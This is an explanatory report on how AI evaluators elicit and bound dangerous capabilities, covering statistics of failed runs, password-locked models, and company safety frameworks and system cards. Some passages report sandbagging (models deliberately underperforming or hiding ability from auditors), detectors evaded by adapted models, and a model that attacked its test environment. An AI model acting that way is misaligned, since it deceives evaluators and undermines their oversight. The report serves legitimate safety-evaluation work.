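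The strongest objection is that attackers can get more out of a model as time passes after the test. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. Falling prices also let more people afford larger budgets. If the 5.4 percentage points per doubling in AISI's example held, a tenfold fall in price would gain an attacker with the same money about 18 points. The effect of new scaffolds is harder to predict, and *AgentXploit* shows that a new scaffold can matter more than a fourfold increase in tokens.

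Matching today's attacker is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it needs a safety margin and a date for retesting. A developer that controls access to its model can retest it when a better scaffold appears and tighten the safeguards if needed. Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn people about what a retest finds, so the margin for an open model should cover the improvements its developer expects over the years people will use it.

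### What readers need to know

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if the evaluators don't say how they elicited the result. Evaluators should therefore always report the checkpoint, the prompts, the tools and the scaffold, whether the model's safeguards were on, the limits on tokens, turns and time, and the number of runs. They should also report whether the model could submit more than once and whether it received any signal that an answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

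To interpret a success, readers also need a list of the help the model received, including hints, human advice, corrected failures and any training on similar tasks. Knowing how many tokens the successful runs took helps readers judge who could afford to repeat them. If the evaluators removed one kind of help at a time, they should publish each result.

When a model fails a task, evaluators should say how each run ended, which failures they tried to fix, how much work they put in and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If ten runs all hit a limit of 2 million tokens in the middle of promising work, their failure is weak evidence that the model could not do the task. The evidence is much stronger if the evaluators tried several scaffolds and the runs continued to 100 million tokens with no progress after the first 20 million.

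## Why it is harder to show that a model cannot

Kimi K3 took over "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If that run was genuine, it proves that at least one way of using the model succeeds. If all ten attempts had failed, AISI and CAISI could not have concluded that no way of using it succeeds. No number of failures can prove that, because the claim covers every prompt, scaffold, token budget and round of fine-tuning, including those that nobody has thought of.

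*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompts people have given it. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would bring it out. The capability is hidden if the model possesses it but the evaluator doesn't know a prompt that works. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator therefore has to show that no such prompt exists, which is hard.

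In practice, the gap between the two claims is smaller than it looks. One success shows only that the chance of success was above zero in one set-up. Taken literally, "no way of using the model succeeds" is nearly always false, because even Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks tokens at random has a tiny chance of writing a working attack. Nobody needs to prove anything so strong, because a useful claim of inability is limited, for example "a criminal group with $10,000 has less than a 5% chance of taking over a network like this with this model".

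Repeated failures can support the claim that a model lacks a capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out an attack, and that a capable model would succeed in 30% of runs. A capable model would then have only a 2.8% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures should lower the evaluator's estimate from 50% to about 3%. But if there is also a 20% chance that something in the set-up, such as a poor scaffold, would stop even a capable model every time, the same ten failures lower the estimate only to 18%, and a thousand more could not bring it below about 17%. After the first few failures, an evaluator learns more by changing the set-up than by repeating the same test.

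### What zero successes rule out

If a model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once *n* is above about 10

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

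Ten failures are therefore compatible with a true rate of 26%, not far below the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved on "The Last Ones" in April. The bound also gives little reassurance when attackers can retry. If the true rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Stronger assurance takes many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. For 100 attempts, that is about 5,840 runs. They would cost nearly $1 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy.

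Adding up failures on different tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Rodriguez and colleagues tested solved none of 12 hard hacking challenges. If it tried each one about 25 times, the 300 or so failures limit its average success rate across the 12 to about 1%. But its success rate on any one challenge could still be as high as 11%, and an attacker may need to solve only one.

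Some tasks that a model has "never solved" are ones it can solve, but rarely. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent built on a small model attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and failed every time on 83 of them. Two altered versions of the agent then made 664 further runs at those 83 tasks. Ten of these runs succeeded, solving seven different tasks. The paper treats these successes as what would have happened without any change to the agent, so the original agent would probably have solved a few of the tasks if it had kept trying. All 16 runs failed on each of the other 76 tasks, but 16 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 17% on any one task.

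### Estimating rates too small to observe

A model with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 will usually fail every run an evaluator can feasibly do. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both the same year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

The milestone method divides a task into stages and tests each one separately, starting the model as if it had already completed the earlier stages. Multiplying the results gives the estimate:

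P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1 done) × … × P(last stage | all earlier stages done)

If a task has four stages and the model passes each 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator would have to run the whole task thousands of times to see one success, but 100 tries at each stage would produce about ten successes at each.

The formula is correct only if the model has to pass every milestone in the given order. Højmark and colleagues tested it on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 tries at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the method's 97.5% confidence interval missed the observed success rate on one task. When they counted any run that ended in the right answer, the interval missed on seven tasks, and the estimates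 were consistently too low because the model had reached some answers by other routes.

The other method, expert best-of-N, can be used on tasks without clear stages. At each step, the model writes several possible continuations, and software ranks them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

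Even a model that needs no help gets a low score this way. If a task takes ten steps and the expert accepts the model's first choice every time, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with the model's actual success rates. An expert's guidance can still reveal behaviour the model would rarely show alone, but the resulting estimate does not justify calling a model safe.

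### When every milestone ends in failure

Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unguided tries at each milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what the same 40 failures would show about someone who keeps trying.

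An attacker's chance of success depends on how much progress is lost after a failure. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of passing each of four milestones on any given try, and an attacker can make 100 tries, each at one milestone. The chance of passing all four is about one in a million if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but 1.8% if the attacker keeps the progress already made.

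Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the Gemini record to calculate how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is 169 tries if each failure erases all progress, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof, but only ten if progress is kept. Ten is probably more realistic for many cyberattacks, because an attacker who has taken over one machine on a network can often keep it while working on the next.

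Both numbers depend on an assumption that the tests cannot check: that the model never does better in real use than it did from the evaluator's prepared starting points. A hidden common cause can make this false. Suppose a task has two milestones, and one user in ten has a prompt that gets the model through both, while nobody else can get it through either. Testing each milestone on a random selection of users would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates would give 1%, but 10% of users would complete both milestones.

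### Forecasting from easier cases

Evaluators can also predict how a model would do with many more attempts from its results on tasks it sometimes solves. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that a model's success rates on different problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the distribution to the counts of successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over it, where *p* is the success rate on a problem, to forecast pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They also take more samples from the hardest problems, since those determine pass@k when *k* is large.

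Researchers often made earlier forecasts by fitting a straight line to pass@k on a logarithmic scale. Kazdan and colleagues note that the points on such a line are not independent, because they all come from the same runs, and that the line can predict success rates above 100%. They compared forecasting methods on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each. Their own forecasts came closest to the observed results for *k* up to 1,000.

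Those records cannot be used to test forecasts for success rates below about 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, which excludes attackers who learn from their failures. Singh and Singh checked this kind of forecast on four sets of problems, and it understated the remaining failures only on the school mathematics set. On the other three, it overstated the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, by 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range, which makes a model look safer than it is.

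Without an assumed curve, the counts may be consistent with almost any result from further runs. Singh and Singh prove that if a share *q* of tasks is unsolved after *n* runs each, the share unsolved after *k* runs lies between q^(k/n) and *q*. If half the tasks are unsolved after ten runs, for example, the share unsolved after 100 runs could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. And if a model has failed every run on every task, there are no successes to fit a curve to, so the best fit is a success rate of zero.

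Evaluators can measure how likely a model is to write a particular short answer without waiting for it to do so, even if the chance is one in a million. They multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculated such probabilities for harmful answers to between 100 and 1,000 requests. It then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests by extending a line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the smaller set.

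The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests resemble those in the test. The line is based on only ten requests, so an unrepresentative sample can make it inaccurate. The shortcut would also be hard to use for a long attack on a network, because there is no single text whose probability an evaluator could calculate.

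### Abilities locked behind a password

All these estimates describe a model in the evaluator's set-up, so they do not show whether another approach would have brought out an ability that the tests missed. To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to perform as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when the password was present.

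Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the task called for long answers, such as computer programs or solutions to mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Training on demonstrations worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. A model trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own hidden ability, however many answers it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions developers can draw when they fine-tune a new model on an older model's outputs, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3. In explaining mistakes in code, even training on the reference explanations did not restore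 the model's full performance.

When there are no good demonstrations, evaluators can let the model try repeatedly and reward its right answers. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in several cases, but it works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. One model was locked to imitate a very weak model that almost never solved the mathematics problems, so training had few right answers to reinforce. This limitation is serious when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model may become better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

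Real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than those in password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform well on exactly the locked tasks, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. Failure to unlock a password-locked model is therefore good evidence against an elicitation method, but success is weaker evidence that the method will work on other models.

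### Sandbagging

A model could also hide an ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, as distinct from ordinary failure or open refusal. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce on purpose from sandbagging that arises from what a model has learned. Researchers mostly study the induced kind because they can check their conclusions. A developer might also induce sandbagging to mislead auditors, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to hide their emissions during tests.

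Sandbagging is difficult to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, underperformance is relative to a capability that may be unknown. Asking the model is not conclusive either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly confessed on three, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a contest organised by AISI and others. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers that performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity.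 It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. When the team could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some honest models, which confused the people trying to tell them apart. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can report the higher score in both cases, without knowing why the first score was low.

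This remedy depends on having a correct demonstration of the same task. Demonstrations of other tasks did not reliably work, and neither did training the models to stop refusing. The contest also involved few models and only one team of detectives, and a model that sandbags because of its own goals might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not. In the latest tests of detectors, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that a detector that catches one sandbagging model may miss another adapted to evade it, and that some detectors flag almost any fine-tuned model.

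### What people could extract and what new inputs could unlock

Evaluators need different evidence depending on whether they are worried about what people might do with a model or what the model might do itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds for it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model might do if something in real use unlocks behaviour that the tests did not.

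If 100 full-time experts try to get dangerous help from a model and fail, a lone terrorist with less skill and time will probably fail too. This argument about misuse holds only while conditions stay the same, so evaluators have to repeat the test as methods improve.

An evaluator has no similar comparison for a model that might be holding back, and has to argue either that sandbagging is unlikely or that training would have removed it. Redwood suggests three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend set by earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected. When it wrote this, Redwood judged that models were not capable of targeted sandbagging. That evidence has since weakened because, according to Taylor and colleagues, leading models can recognise tests and imitate less capable systems.

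If a model sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit, because developers constantly train models to do better. Sandbagging on only a few tasks may stand out as an unexpected weakness. It is hardest to detect where nobody knows what score to expect, which is often the case for new dangerous capabilities.

An evaluator who argues that training would have removed sandbagging has to show that the model would also have held back on the training tasks. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one especially important task, such as colluding with other models, and that task is in the test set, the training may not remove the sandbagging.

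Training also has to reward the model's best work. Training on human demonstrations can lower a model's score if the model does better with methods that people wouldn't use. On the RE-Bench research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model might also avoid promising approaches during training, leaving nothing to reward. An evaluator could test how well the model can hold back in this way, but the model might sandbag on that test too.

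### The premises of an argument from inability

A developer that wants to conclude that a model cannot cause some harm has to rely on more than a low score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind such arguments. With the test result added, the argument runs:

1. The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model could not use any of them unless it could also do the test tasks.
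3. The tests brought out performance at least as good as the model could show in real use.
4. The model failed the test tasks.
5. So the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion follows, but each premise needs its own evidence. The unintended router fault in Zero Energy shows how easily the first premise can be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to list every route that human criminals would find. They are much less hopeful about listing every route for an AI system acting on its own, which could notice routes that people miss.

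Højmark and colleagues' results bear on the second premise. They chose tasks in which each stage seemed to depend on the one before, but models still reached many correct answers without passing every milestone. A test task that looks necessary to an expert may only be how experts do the work. It is safer to test a step that no route can avoid, such as obtaining the material for a physical weapon, although people can supply the material themselves.

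The third premise is easiest to defend for misuse when evaluators have more access than users. If evaluators can fine-tune a version without safeguards, while the public can use only a monitored service, their results may well exceed what most users could achieve. But METR (2026) notes that a score at a fixed level of spending is less informative if scores keep rising with more spending. For a model acting alone, there is no human attacker to compare with, so evaluators would have to get close to the limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done so.

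METR recommends basic checks before evaluators conclude from a model's failures that it lacks a capability. The model should follow instructions, use its tools properly and make a reasonable attempt at the goal, and it should not be noticeably worse at these things than earlier generations of models. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators should use the one that performs best. These checks can expose a faulty set-up, but passing them does not show that the elicitation was good enough.

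A record of failures does not fully support even the fourth premise. It puts an upper bound on the success rate, and only for tasks like those tested. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. The conclusion should therefore include a probability, a type of attacker and a budget, and it can be no more certain than the least certain premise.

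### Failing at something much easier

The best evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task is that it fails at a much easier ability the task requires, which evaluators call a precursor. For instance, a model that cannot write a simple working program will not write a sophisticated one with a hidden back door.

Failures on easy tasks are more informative than failures on hard ones because a capable model would rarely fail them. Suppose a model that can carry out some attack succeeds in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 90% of attempts at a simple exercise that the attack depends on. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 35% for the attack and one in ten billion for the exercise. Ten failures at the exercise are therefore overwhelming evidence that a model can't carry out the attack, unless something in the set-up caused them all.

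Easy tasks reduce that worry too. Evaluators can usually find good demonstrations for fine-tuning, and they can run many different exercises cheaply, so one badly designed task matters less. Sandbagging would also be easier to notice, because the model would have to do worse than older models at something ordinary. And if the model falls far short of what the attack needs, a better prompt or a larger token budget is less likely to close the gap.

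The argument still depends on the precursor being necessary. Models do not always learn simple skills before difficult ones, as people tend to. Barnett and Thiergart say there are no good methods for predicting which capabilities will appear first, though it seems fairly safe to treat some, such as basic programming, as precursors. A model may also not need the easier task. For example, a model that hijacked computers would not have to rent them.

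Precursors can warn of a danger only if they appear early enough. If a 32-step attack requires every step to succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes the attack less than once in 1,000 runs, so it will almost certainly fail every test of the whole attack. At 90% per step it finishes about 3% of the time, and at 95%, about 19%. Tests of single steps would show the danger while complete runs were still failing, but a single new model could raise the success rate per step from 80% to 95%. Barnett and Thiergart add that a precursor and the dangerous capability might appear at the same time if both depend on the same underlying skill.

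As models improve, they fail fewer of the easier tasks, so there is less evidence that they cannot do the harder ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed most of the medium hacking challenges, which gave Rodriguez and colleagues good reason to think that it could not carry out a whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, took over Zero Energy every time. An evaluator who wanted to show that it could not break into a better-defended network would find few easier attacks that it fails, and would have to rely mainly on its failures at the hardest tasks, which are the weakest evidence that it lacks the ability.

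## How developers and outside evaluators turn results into decisions

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before release, even if the best evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability is that it has repeatedly failed very hard tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for this choice. All three define levels of capability and attach safeguards to them, but they differ on what evidence puts a model above or below a level.

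### The rules at three companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for models in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

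OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can then order slower and more expensive work, such as testing by human experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. No fixed number of successes determines the group's judgment, so it can decide that a model with high scores is still below the threshold.

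Under OpenAI's framework, testers should try to get about as much out of the model as the attackers OpenAI is worried about could. That means using the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later achieve.

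Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic used to require staff to make a positive case that a model was below a threshold. They had to test a version not trained to refuse, allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use, and forecast how much more capability further elicitation might bring out before the next round of tests. If they could not make the case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

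Anthropic substantially revised its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around Risk Reports and sets rules for their contents, publication and outside review. Separate chapters contain a safety roadmap and recommendations for the whole industry. A report can describe mixed evidence better than a pass or fail, but it gives outsiders less of a fixed standard to hold the company to.

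Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. Google runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold, set so that a model should reach it before the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's conclusion that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but did not help attackers enough to reach the critical level.

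An alert leads to a broader assessment, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as identifying the risks, analysing the model's capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Earlier versions of the framework committed Google to testing models with the kinds of scaffold people were likely to build for them. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

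The alert threshold is useful because it lets Google say that a model needs closer study without claiming to have shown that it is dangerous. OpenAI's automated tests serve a similar purpose, but its public ratings usually give only the final level.

Some other companies' policies don't cover elicitation at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in seven companies' policies and on accountability in 12.

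### Industry guidance and the EU Code

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, has described how developers can justify a conclusion that the risk is acceptable. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, it is probably no more dangerous. A model that scores about the same can also pass if it will have the same safeguards.
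- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. If the model cannot supply it, the obstacle remains.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of a realistic but harmless version of the attack, with and without the model, and measures the difference.

Relative assessments require few resources, but they are mainly useful for models behind the frontier. They cannot rule out dangerous capability in a model that is more capable than every earlier one, because there is no stronger model to compare it with. Bottleneck assessments depend on the experts being right about what attackers need. Threat simulations avoid that assumption, but the Forum warns that they need enough statistical power to detect an effect, and recruiting enough people takes time and money.

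The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to combine the three flexibly and does not set a number of runs or a success rate for any of them. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that companies still find it hard to set cyber thresholds and to judge whether a model has crossed them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to elicitation that matches what people misusing the model could achieve and that reduces the risk of sandbagging. They must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly because the tests may have missed some of the model's ability. The Code suggests that evaluators will usually need at least 20 working days.

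METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws on the Code, has separate standards for evaluators' qualifications, their resources and the rigour of their tests. OpenAI (2026) published a further framework in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. Neither the Code nor the company frameworks specify how many successes amount to a capability, so readers have to find the evidence behind each decision in the system cards.

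### What system cards report

Developers vary widely in how much detail they report about their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies' reporting in July 2025. It found that Anthropic had reported more than ten biology and chemistry tests of Claude Opus 4, with comparisons to people and to other models, and it found none for DeepSeek's R1.

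Later cards include some useful improvements. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed how performance changed with the amount of reasoning the model did, instead of giving a single score, so readers can see whether more reasoning was still improving the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that bear on each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it harder for a company to emphasise whichever result suits its conclusion, if it sorts the tests before it sees the scores.

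A small sample can still leave a model's ability uncertain. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics for the test. If a model's estimates pointed the right way in 15 of the 21 cases, the 95% interval for its true accuracy would run from about 48% to 89%, a range that includes both chance performance and excellent forecasting.

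A score of zero is just as hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes a test of whether a model would attack the systems around an exercise instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but the post does not give the number of tests. No attempts in 20 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14%, and none in 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%.

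The same post reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to talk it into giving cyber assistance that OpenAI forbids, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts better, because the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* attempts, which is pass^k applied to a defence. Both tests leave out the public product's other safeguards, which would stop some of the attempts that the model allows.

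Readers also have to check which version of a model a score describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2. A test of Mythos 5.2 therefore better measures what the model can do, while a test of Fable 5.2 better measures what most users can get from it. OpenAI's published benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra likewise come from Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product.

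Developers also use different words to connect scores to conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is "treating" its models as High, whereas OpenAI later wrote that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" their thresholds, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model passed the company's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns help with new and more destructive ones. It acknowledges some uncertainty about CB-2.

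| Model | Developer's conclusion | What its publications add about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | Performance at several levels of reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity | Benchmark results from the access programme for defenders |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Meets Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement | Threshold tests listed separately from informational ones |
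| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Meets CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty | One model, released with two sets of safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level | Same conclusion as for Gemini 3 Pro |

A model "treated as High" gets the same safeguards as one that "meets High", but only "meets High" requires strong evidence that the model has the capability. Someone who compares only the ratings could think that two models had shown the same ability when the developer had only been unable to rule it out in one of them.

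### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

Anthropic made the first well-known decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model's weights. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but under its policy at the time, this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

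OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company said it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The clearest case came a year later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. The company moved tests into isolated environments, tightened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. It also paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

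On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. A model can reach Critical by developing working "zero-day" exploits in many well-protected systems without human help. These exploits use flaws that a system's maintainers do not yet know about. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

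If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, its staff would have spent more than three weeks developing a model with Critical capability under weaker controls. The case supports the precaution, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had been necessary.

### Unequal costs of error

The usual argument for acting early is that wrongly declaring a model harmless can cost far more than adding safeguards it does not need. Let *P* be the probability that the model has the capability, *m* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *c* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having when:

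P × m > c

Suppose that the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm if the model has the capability. They are worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it does. Ten failed runs rarely bring the chance below that level. In the earlier example of a set-up that might defeat even a capable model, ten failures still left an 18% chance that the model could carry out the attack.

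The case for applying safeguards early is stronger because a developer can relax them later if better tests show they are unnecessary, but it cannot undo a theft of the weights or recall a model that people have downloaded. Waiting also gives evaluators time to look for better evidence, as OpenAI did in August.

But safeguards can seriously disrupt useful work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected these disruptions to be greater at launch than it ultimately intended, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. Anthropic's biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 also block some harmless uses.

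In cybersecurity, this burden can itself cause harm. Defenders often have to do what attackers do, such as finding a flaw and proving it can be exploited. If safeguards stop a hospital's security team from doing so, the flaw may remain for a criminal to exploit with another tool. The argument from unequal harms is therefore weaker in cybersecurity than for biological weapons, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help. Offering the full model to approved users reduces the problem, as long as small organisations can get approval too.

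Critics also object that precaution makes thresholds vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough. A rule that applies whenever a company "cannot rule out" a capability adds to the vagueness. No finite set of tests can rule out a capability completely, so the rule, taken literally, would put every model over every threshold. Companies evidently mean that the capability is too likely to ignore, but neither of OpenAI's Astra announcements gives a probability.

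Without a stated probability, a company can apply the rule selectively. Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4 in 2025 and treated it as over the threshold. It was also somewhat unsure whether Fable 5.1 had reached CB-2, but concluded that the model had not and kept the same biology safeguards. Both decisions may be right, since Anthropic may have been much less unsure about Fable 5.1, but outsiders can't check this when they see only the word "uncertainty".

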